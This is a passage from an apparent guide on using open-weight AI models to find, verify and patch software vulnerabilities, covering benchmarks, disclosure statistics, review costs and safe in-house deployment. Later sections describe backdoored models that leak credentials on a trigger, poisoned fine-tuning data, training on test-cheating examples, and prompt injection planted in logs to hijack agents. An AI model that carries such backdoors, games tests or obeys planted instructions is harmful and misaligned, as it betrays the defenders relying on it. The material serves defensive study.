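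The researchers start from CVE entries and from bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. For each flaw, they find the code change that fixed it and build the program as it was just before and just after the fix. As in CyberGym, the model has to find an input that crashes only the older version, so a computer can check any number of attempts without a person. The researchers remove CVE flaws that existing models can easily trigger, and write a description where the programmers' own notes are poor.

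GLM-5.2 then works through the tasks with written instructions from the researchers to inspect the program, try inputs systematically, check the evidence and change approach when a check fails. It solved 46.5% of tasks in 15-minute attempts with these instructions, compared with 43.3% in one-hour attempts without them. The researchers then train another open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, on only the successful attempts. The resulting model, OpenAegis, does not need the written instructions.

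| Open-weight model | Parameters | CyberGym tasks solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, before training | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 58.1% |

Training nearly doubled Qwen's score, and OpenAegis did better than its larger teacher. Across all its attempts, OpenAegis built programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, compared with 155 for the original Qwen, and it less often submitted several guesses for one task. Z.ai reported a much higher score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the time limits and harnesses differ.

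Part of OpenAegis's lead depends on how the harness manages the model's memory. When the record of an attempt nearly fills that memory, the harness has the model summarise the confirmed evidence, failed attempts and remaining ideas. With the full record instead of summaries, OpenAegis solved 52.1%, about the same as Kimi K2.7. A team that downloads the model without setting up this summarising should expect a lower score.

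It is less clear how much OpenAegis would help a company scan its own code. In its usual form, CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can find unreported flaws. The benchmark also draws on OSS-Fuzz, so OpenAegis may have trained on similar flaws from the same projects. Lebovic found that the original Qwen 3.5 did very badly on his penetration tests despite good scores on public benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also trained OpenAegis to write patches and answer security questions, but say they haven't yet evaluated those skills as rigorously.

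A large software company could build tasks in the same way from years of its own repaired bugs. The model would then train on the company's own code, and the training data would never have to leave the company. The training would be expensive, however, since Yang and colleagues used 256 graphics processors. Smaller companies would do better to improve the instructions in their harness. Doing so had a large effect on GLM-5.1 and took almost no engineering work.

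The networking company Cisco made a family of very small specialised models, Antares, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. According to Cisco's *Antares-350M*, the smallest model receives a report of a vulnerability, searches the code with ordinary commands and lists the files that probably contain the flaw. Cisco trained it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that the models learn to try a different approach when a lead fails.

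Antares-350M did better at this task than much larger general models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemma-4-31B. But its F1 score for picking the right files was 0.135, so most of its suggestions were wrong, or it missed most of the right files, or both. It could be useful as a cheap first step to suggest where a stronger model should look, but a company can't assume the files it leaves out are safe. Antares is also not open-weight in the usual sense, because Cisco vets who can download the models. A team may have to apply for access, as it would for a hosted programme.

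### Results in real software

The largest claim about vulnerabilities found in real software comes from Z.ai. When it launched GLM-5.3, the company published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and Apache projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ledger lists 1,097 as critical or high severity.

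Outsiders can check very few of these findings so far. According to noze, the ledger had disclosed the details of only 53, or about 2%, by 18 August. The rest were under embargo, which is normal while the owners prepare fixes, but it means nobody outside the process can say how many are real, new or serious. The finders' own severity ratings are also weak evidence, because the owners in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study often considered such ratings too high.

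Organisations other than Z.ai, the developer, submitted most of the findings. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. This shows that outside organisations are using AI to search for flaws on a large scale. The total therefore reflects the work of several teams, with their own staff and tools, as well as what GLM-5.3 can find.

Google's Chrome browser provides firmer evidence, though on a smaller scale. Lbath and colleagues report that in April, Chrome confirmed vulnerabilities that an agent had found using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Experts have examined Chrome's code for years, and the people who confirmed the flaws are responsible for that code and had no reason to favour the model. Lbath and colleagues treat this as the point when open-weight models could find and prove real flaws without human help, about ten months after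 the first AI system of any kind could do so.

The same review rates open-weight models as having reached expert precision in October 2026, meaning that their reports prove correct about as often as an expert's. This rating rests on a single result from Galea Curmi and Wilde, in which 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were correct. However, the model found only 50 of the 265 known flaws per scan, so a company that used it alone would have missed most of what other models found. Galea Curmi and Wilde have also used their method on other open-source programs, and one of the two researchers is publicly credited with reporting a flaw in python-multipart, a widely used component for handling uploaded files. They don't attribute that discovery to a particular model.

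Outside security companies and universities, few businesses have publicly described finding flaws in their own products with open-weight models. That may be partly because a company has little reason to publish flaws it has already repaired. The best evidence that such scanning works therefore comes from outsiders examining open-source code, although Lbath and colleagues conclude that scanning helps most when the people doing it can also fix the code.

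### When an open-weight model is the wrong choice

A hosted model is the better choice for a company that needs the most thorough search available and is free to send its code outside. Based on the August figures, a company using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus 5 would have saved $0.21 per flaw found but missed 84% of the flaws instead of 41%. Repeated scans would only partly close that gap. In the July audit, GLM-5.2 found 14% of the known flaws in an average scan and 22% in five scans combined.

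Open-weight models can also lose accuracy sharply as programs get larger. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* reports that Kimi K3 averaged an F1 of about 6% on the largest program tested, while GLM and the leading closed models averaged around 20%. Further runs on the same program gave similar results. A team should therefore include its largest program in any trial, since a model that does well on a small program may be nearly useless on a large one.

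All five models in Semgrep's July audit missed the same 19 of the 27 known flaws, and Semgrep's own product found only two of those 19. In about half of the missed cases, the relevant checks were spread across several parts of the program, and the model would have had to follow a request through all of them. The others were surprisingly simple. The models found missing checks in the code for downloading files, a textbook example of this flaw, but missed the same mistake in the code for documents and prompts. Switching to a closed model would not have solved this, and companies should still pay for an expert review of software that handles money or medical records.

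Open-weight models are also weaker at the long chains of reasoning needed to combine several minor flaws into a serious one. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which had access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, ran it and other leading models in the same harness. The other models found many of the same bugs, but they tended to describe a bug and then stop without showing whether anyone could exploit it, while Mythos Preview combined minor bugs into a working attack. Extra time doesn't seem to make up for this. eWeek reports that on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 247 in six. This matters to defenders because a company with hundreds of minor bugs needs to know which few are dangerous together.

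A team that can't check the output should not run its own scanner. The noisier open-weight models produce a lot of reports that need checking. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, about a third of the reports from MiniMax-M3 were false or unresolved, even after the model had reviewed them itself. With the less stable models, somebody also has to decide whether a flaw that appears in one scan out of five is real. If nobody on the staff can read the code well enough to check the findings, the company will get more from a scanning service that checks its own findings and proposes fixes, or from installing the updates it already has.

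## Checking findings and getting fixes installed

A vulnerability stays dangerous until the people who run the software install a working fix. After a scan reports a suspected flaw, someone has to confirm it is real, decide how urgent it is and tell the code's maintainers. Programmers then write, test and release a patch, and every affected organisation has to install it. A model can speed up parts of this work but has little effect on some of the slowest steps.

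| Step | How a model can help | What usually sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Writes an input or test that triggers the flaw | Expert time, unless software can check the result |
| Rank | Explains who could reach the flaw and what they could do | Knowledge of how the organisation uses the program |
| Report | Removes duplicates and drafts the report | The time maintainers have to read it |
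| Patch | Drafts a change to the code | A programmer who understands the change and accepts it |
| Test | Writes new tests and looks for ways round the patch | Review of anything the patch changes for users |
| Release | Checks which versions need the fix | The release calendar |
| Update | Matches the fix to a list of affected machines | Compatibility tests, downtime and users who postpone |

### What happened to the Glasswing findings

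Figures from Anthropic's Project Glasswing show how far fixing can fall behind finding. By 22 May 2026 the company had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme. A common summary of the results is 23,019 candidates, 1,587 confirmed serious flaws, 530 reported and 75 patched. That summary is misleading, because the figures don't follow one group of flaws from start to finish:

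- **23,019** is the number of candidates of every severity, before anyone reviewed them. The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical.
- **1,587** is the number of real flaws among the 1,752 high- or critical-rated candidates that people had examined. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Aspen Digital describes all 1,587 as confirmed high or critical, which is a mistake.
- **530** is Anthropic's estimate of how many high or critical flaws it had reported to maintainers. Some went out without an independent check, and for those the severity is the model's own rating.
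- **75** is the number of those 530 for which Anthropic knew of a patch.

Most of the drop from 23,019 to 1,587 consists of candidates that no one had yet examined, so it does not measure the model's accuracy. About nine in ten of the candidates that people did examine were real.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing details. Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released unannounced. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

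The first explanation can be checked against later totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the main figures from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, so the May figures differ from those above.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
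| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the 90 days had run out by late August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still have no known patch. This figure is approximate because Anthropic has since removed duplicate and withdrawn findings from its totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The November figures also include findings from other Claude models.

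Reporting also has a backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 findings had gone to maintainers without outside review. A patch in this table means only that a fix exists, because Anthropic doesn't track how many users have installed it.

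Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's data. In a September analysis for the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without releasing the details. The number of patches is probably the most reliable figure, and Anthropic calls it a more reliable indicator than the share of findings that reviewers confirm.

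Companies can fix vulnerabilities much faster in code they own. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A company that scans its own products can therefore expect quicker results than Glasswing's if it gives its programmers time to make the repairs.

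### Proving that a flaw is real

Software can confirm some flaws with little human help. For example, a tester can run a program with a memory-error detector, which stops the program when it mishandles memory. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. A model that writes a working test input saves most of that time, and anyone can rerun the input to check that the flaw is real.

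The flaw behind a crash may already be known, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. Crashes can therefore need a lot of sorting, as CyberGym's results show. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed versions in which programmers had already fixed the target flaw. According to the project page by Wang and colleagues, 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest version of the software. After removing duplicates, the researchers confirmed ten new vulnerabilities, which had existed for 969 days on average.

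The ratio of 84 crashes to one new flaw, which noze calculated from nine confirmed flaws instead of ten, is too pessimistic a guide to vulnerability searches. This is because the agents were trying to reproduce old flaws, and most of their inputs had no effect on current software. When Wang and colleagues had agents look for new flaws in 431 projects, GPT-5 caused 56 crashes that led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about 2.5 crashes for each.

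Missing access checks are harder to confirm automatically, because the program doesn't crash and may be working as intended. A model can write a test in which one user requests another's record, but someone who knows the company's rules has to say whether the request should have failed.

### Deciding what to fix first

A model's severity rating is a poor basis for deciding which flaws to fix first. Garrity looked at Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own work, but they know which parts of a program outsiders can reach.

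The US cybersecurity agency CISA tells federal agencies deciding which flaws to fix first to consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and what they would gain. Only the last two depend mainly on the flaw itself, so a moderate flaw in a public login page may need attention before a critical one in a program that runs on a single isolated machine. A model can apply these criteria to a long list of flaws, but it needs an accurate inventory of the organisation's systems.

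Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, but they can do so very quickly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that only about 1% of the vulnerabilities registered in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of the year. VulnCheck also counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in 2025, and about 29% of these were attacked on or before the day their public record appeared. A team can therefore install most fixes on its normal schedule and should reserve emergency work for the few urgent ones.

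### The cost of a real finding

Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate what AI-assisted vulnerability work costs. They divide the total into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating candidates, including computing and tools. C_V is the cost of validating them, and C_I is the cost of showing what an attacker could do with the real ones. C_R is the cost of preparing a fix with its tests and explanation, and C_T is the cost of the time maintainers spend reviewing and releasing it.

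Validation deserves the most attention when a team compares models, because people have to review false candidates as well as real ones:

C_V = number of candidates × hours per review × hourly cost

Cost per real flaw = (C_G + C_V) ÷ number of real flaws

Suppose it costs $100 to review each candidate finding. A company spends $600 on an open-weight model, which produces 100 candidates, 10 of them real. It also spends $1,500 on a closed model, which produces 40 candidates, 12 of them real. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

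| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating candidates | $600 | $1,500 |
| Cost of reviewing all of them | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| **Cost per real flaw** | **$1,060** | **$458** |
| Candidates left after an automatic check | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Cost of reviewing those | $1,450 | $1,340 |
| **Cost per real flaw with the check** | **$205** | **$237** |

The open-weight model costs less to run but more than twice as much per real flaw found, because reviewers have to read 90 false candidates. The lower half of the table adds a free automatic check that removes 95% of the false candidates and keeps all the real ones. The open-weight model then costs less per real flaw than the other model. The fractions in the table are averages over many scans.

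The open-weight model's cost advantage is easily lost, though. The check has to remove slightly more than 90% of the false candidates for the open-weight model to cost less than the closed one. Even if the check removes 95%, the closed model is cheaper when a review costs more than about $195. The closed model also finds two more real flaws, and the formula leaves out the cost of flaws that stay in the software.

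A check this good is plausible for memory errors, because a computer can run the program on each input and detect any crash. It is much less plausible for missing access checks. Open-weight models also don't always produce a higher share of false reports than closed models. In Semgrep's August test, GLM-5.2's reports were correct more often than Claude Opus 5's, though GLM-5.2 missed many more flaws. A team should use its own test results in the formula.

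Real review costs could easily be higher than $100. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox's code, Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 reports as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report takes between half an hour and two hours to review, at $100 to $250 an hour. Reviewing all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, which is $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. Mozilla did not publish its actual review times, so these figures only indicate the rough scale.

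The formula for the cost of a finished repair is more optimistic than the one for a real finding. It adds the costs of preparing and reviewing fixes but still divides by the number of real flaws, which assumes that every flaw leads to an accepted fix. If maintainers fix only half of the flaws, a company should divide by the number fixed. Based on Glasswing's record so far, that correction would be large.

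### The burden on maintainers

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who spend their own time checking false reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives the example of the data-transfer tool curl, where about 15% of vulnerability reports used to be valid. In 2025 the number of reports rose to a record while the valid share fell to 5%, so maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

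Submission forms, attempts to detect AI-written text and checks on the sender's reputation didn't screen reports well enough. In early 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. People kept sending them, and the AI-assisted ones became much better. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said the maintainers were now spending several hours a day on good reports. Accurate reports are far more useful than false ones, but they create more work because maintainers have to repair the flaw instead of dismissing the report.

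Even a strong model sends some false reports. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five flaws in curl. The maintainers concluded that one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that whoever runs the search should pay for checking the results before reporting them. They recommend measuring accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time instead of the number of candidates. A useful report would include:

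- an input or test that reproduces the flaw, and the versions it affects
- an explanation of how an attacker could reach it
- a proposed patch, with a test that will fail if the flaw returns
- a description of what the patch changes and what it might break

An open-weight model can prepare most of this package cheaply. A company that finds a flaw in a component it depends on should have one of its own programmers check the package before sending it. If nobody on its staff can do that, it could pay a specialist, which is fairer than leaving an unpaid volunteer to check the model's work.

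### Patches written by AI

A model can produce a patch in minutes, but the patch has to meet several conditions. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) lists the main ones: the patch must apply cleanly, the program must compile, the flaw must be gone, and everything else must still work. A patch can easily remove the flaw but break other parts of the program. *DeepDiff* (2026) gives the example of a patch that stops the attack by rejecting every input, which also makes the program useless.

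Models often failed the security condition in tests from early 2026. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that only 24.8% of AI-written patches were fully correct, while 51.4% failed on both security and function. The patches still preserved most of what the programs did, with an average score of 0.83 out of 1 for function but only 0.25 for security. A team that relied on a project's ordinary tests could therefore accept many patches that left the flaw open.

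A stricter test repeats the original attack after the patch is applied. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment that did this for 23 vulnerabilities in Python software. The best of twelve models fixed only five. Newer models write better code and would probably fix more, but there is little direct evidence of how well current open-weight models write security patches. A good score for finding flaws is therefore no reason to trust a model's patches.

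People write incomplete patches too. Among the 759 CyberGym crashes, Wang and colleagues found 17 cases in which the original programmers had fixed a flaw only partly. A model can help here by attacking the patch. A careful procedure, whoever wrote the patch, would be:

1. Confirm that the original test triggers the flaw in the old version and not in the new one.
2. Run the project's full set of tests.
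3. Ask a model, preferably not the one that wrote the patch, to find other inputs that reach the same flaw.
4. Have a programmer who knows the code read the change and decide whether its side effects are acceptable.
5. Keep the new test, so that a later change cannot bring the flaw back unnoticed.

The fourth step is the slowest, and the most tempting to skip when many patches are waiting. Happe and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit overworked maintainers by hiding a new vulnerability in a helpful-looking fix. They cite research in which automated defences detected only about 62% of such attempts.

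### How a public fix can help an attacker

Mozilla describes security fixes for Firefox as ordinary improvements so that they don't attract attention during the patch gap, the period when a fix is public but has not reached users. An expert used to need a lot of time to find the important fixes and work out how to attack the flaws behind them.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do this work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases. The researchers gave the model each version of the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it did the rest without help. If a user opened a prepared web page, the attack could read a file from their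 computer and send it away.

Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest successful one took about 12. The computing for an attack cost about $1,000 at providers' prices. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could do the same.

The $1,000 excludes most of the research cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Someone starting from nothing might need less, but would be unlikely to succeed with the first $1,000 they spent.

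The six successes were also not independent tests, because the versions were consecutive releases, current between 17 September and 26 October, that shared much of their code. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that attacks on the latest versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered in every attempt. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, though the researchers did not establish whether such attacks would still work.

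The same method failed against Google's Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better at this kind of work. The experiment also provides no evidence of how often criminals do this.

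Keeping source code private gives only limited protection. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and eight from 18 Firefox patches. The slowest Windows attack took less than six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same without source code, but expects the threat to grow as these models improve.

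### Releasing and installing fixes faster

Ament and colleagues advise software projects to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the main release more quickly. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the experiment produced attacks in under two days, so a fix that sits in public code for a week may reach users too late.

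When an open-source project prepares a fix in private, fewer people can review it before release. A small project may also have no private system for testing. It could still prepare the fix with a few trusted reviewers and publish the code and the update on the same day. A model can shorten the preparation by running tests and checking older versions for the same flaw, which leaves the reviewers more time to examine the change itself.

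Releasing a fix faster doesn't help organisations that are slow to install it. Axios notes that IT teams often have to test updates to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. Aspen Digital cited a median of 43 days to resolve a known exploited flaw. For an organisation that takes that long, a model that saves two days of analysis shortens the exposure by less than 5%.

Organisations should measure how long updates take to reach their machines, separately for browsers, servers and specialised equipment. Most can let browsers update automatically, since a faulty browser update is usually easy to reverse. A team can install a server update on a few machines first, then on the rest within hours if nothing breaks. A model can read the release notes, identify affected systems and write the compatibility tests, but a manager still has to approve the downtime.

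Some equipment can't be patched this quickly. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. A hospital may wait even longer for a manufacturer to approve a change to a medical device. Until the update arrives, the hospital can limit which machines connect to the device, turn off unused functions and monitor the device's network traffic. Anthropic similarly recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs because they still offer protection when a patch is late.

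## Vetting and running an open-weight model safely

A team that runs a model in-house takes over the security work that a hosted model's provider would otherwise do. In October, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on this work. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces the guidance as a shared set of risk definitions, tests and controls. It covers 30 types of risk, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). The two companies don't treat open weights as dangerous in themselves, because the risk also depends on how a team uses the model and what safeguards it adds.

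The team may also lose some legal protection. According to the law firm Cooley's guide for companies, *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a self-hosted model may come without a provider's promise to cover losses from harmful or inaccurate output.

### The preparation in order

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model ready before an incident. The steps below are ordered so that each can limit the damage if an earlier one missed something.

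| Step | What the team does | Ready when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the source | Downloads the files from the developer's own account and checks that nobody has altered them | The team has recorded the exact version and who checked it |
| 2. Test in isolation | Runs the model on a machine with no internet access and no real passwords | The model passes the team's own test and attempts no unexpected connections |
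| 3. Limit tools and credentials | Gives the agent copies of the evidence and short-lived accounts that can only read | Someone who took over the agent could not change a live system |
| 4. Log actions | Records every request, command and result | The agent cannot edit the record, and someone regularly reads a sample |
| 5. Require approval for changes | Has a person approve the exact command before it affects accounts, code or live machines | The harness blocks unapproved changes, whatever the model attempts |
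| 6. Rehearse | Works through an old incident with the normal network disconnected | The staff on duty can start the model and build a timeline without help |

### Confirming where the files came from

Other people have often modified an open-weight model before a team downloads it. Volunteers compress large models to fit smaller machines, or retrain them to refuse fewer requests, and upload the results under similar names. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that such changes can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal them. They advise teams to "establish provenance before behavior", which means proving that the files match those the developer published before testing how the model behaves.

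The best proof that a model file is authentic is a cryptographic signature, which only someone with the developer's secret key can produce. Some developers publish only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the download is intact, but an intruder who took over the developer's account could replace both the file and the hash. Comparing hashes from two independent places reduces that risk. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

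Some older file formats for model weights can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The safetensors format is safer because it stores only the numbers and their labels. Some models need extra code from the download page, and a programmer should read that code before anyone runs it.

Security teams may be tempted by copies of open models that strangers have altered to remove refusals, but these copies could contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in a small open model using only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When they ran the model in OpenAI's Codex harness and the input contained the trigger, the model leaked the project's credentials. Markovic reports that the researchers concluded almost none of the security tools companies run today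 would detect this.

A team that wants fewer refusals should first check whether the official version refuses its work. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's tests. If refusals get in the way, the team can fine-tune the official version in-house, which is more work than using a version modified by a stranger but avoids having to trust one.

### Hidden behaviour from training

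A signature proves who published a model, but the developer may still have trained it on bad data, deliberately or not. Nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties that backdoored models share and presents them as groundwork for a practical scanner. Newer model designs may offer new places to hide a backdoor. Markovic cites work by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which small changes to a model's built-in memory planted a lasting backdoor.

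The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour in a widely used model is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code for security flaws and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 human-graded answers.

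R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request did not describe a customer. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a 43% increase that CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

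CrowdStrike's preferred explanation for the insecure code is that training to satisfy Chinese content rules taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this, but it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suspects CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad case, because the 27.2% applies to one very specific customer. Each description produced only 250 answers, and the worst of 121 results usually overstates the true rate somewhat. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reports that, without any trigger, a Western model with 120 billion parameters produced vulnerable code 16% of the time and one with 70 billion did so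 51% of the time. The second rate is higher than R1's 27.2% for a Tibetan control system.

The study does not show that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro behaves this way, but its method is easy to copy. A team can give a model the same patching or triage task twenty times with the organisation's name, country and customers in the request, and twenty times without them. A large difference in the quality of the results is a good reason to choose another model. For a newspaper in Taiwan or a Uyghur rights group, this test matters more than benchmark scores.

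### Poisoned data in a team's own fine-tuning

A team that fine-tunes a model can introduce a backdoor through its own training data. Checking each dataset separately, for example by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour, can miss the poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless data can activate poisoned data that had almost no effect alone.

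In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it mentioned another name.

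Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Suppose the model learns how much the task and the trigger each contribute to the behaviour:

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data shows only their combined effect. The model tends to link the behaviour to the task, and it responds normally when someone asks about another subject. The clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the behaviour. Training on them pushes the task's effect towards zero, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation for the behaviour.

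The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction that only the grading mattered. When trained only on these examples, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with that instruction present, about the same as before training. The rate was 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. All the language models in these experiments were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The backdoor appeared only when there were enough poisoned examples with a consistent trigger.

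Security teams should take this seriously because their best training material often contains text that attackers wrote. An intruder who expected a company to train a model on its old incidents could plant a repeated phrase in the logs, and the company's normal records would supply the contrasting clean examples. There is no public case of this, and it would take considerable patience. Still, a team should test the final model after training on all the combined data, and keep the original for comparison. Because the team can't test for a trigger it doesn't know, it also needs the limits on tools and credentials.

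### Instructions planted in logs and malware

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in data so that a model reading it will follow the attacker's instructions. Defenders are unusually exposed to it because intruders write much of the text in the evidence that defenders examine. File names, web requests and comments inside malware can contain text aimed at the model, such as a claim that the activity is part of an authorised test and needs no investigation.

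CAISI measured resistance to this kind of attack, which it calls agent hijacking, in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. It ran agents in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted instructions in that material to try to make them carry out a malicious task. It tried 31 publicly known attacks against each model and used the most effective one in each of 12 situations, but none hijacked GLM-5.2.

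CAISI then used an automated system that kept improving its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one kind of planted text. The closed models also had their providers' extra safeguards switched on, while the open-weight models ran without any, as they would on a team's own server. A team could narrow the gap by adding its own filter.

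The result is a marked improvement on earlier Chinese models. According to VentureBeat, CAISI's previous evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, 2025), found DeepSeek 12 times as susceptible to hijacking. A team should therefore look for a result on the exact model it plans to use, because Chinese open-weight models vary widely in their resistance to hijacking.

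The improving attacks probably matter most to defenders, because an attacker who knows which open-weight model a company runs can download it and practise on it in private as often as necessary, with no provider to notice. Keeping the choice of model confidential helps a little. CAISI's tests used office data rather than disguised malware or millions of log lines, so even GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks doesn't show that it can safely read an intruder's files.

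The safest arrangement gives the agent that reads attacker-controlled material no credentials, no internet access and no ability to change anything. The agent returns its findings in a fixed format, such as a list of addresses with the log lines that contain them, and separate software checks the format before passing the findings on. A successful prompt injection can then produce a wrong answer but cannot leak the evidence or unlock an account. Wrong answers are still dangerous in triage, where an intruder may want the agent to close an alert. Teams can get some protection by having ordinary software escalate certain alerts whatever the model concludes.

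### Models that break their own rules

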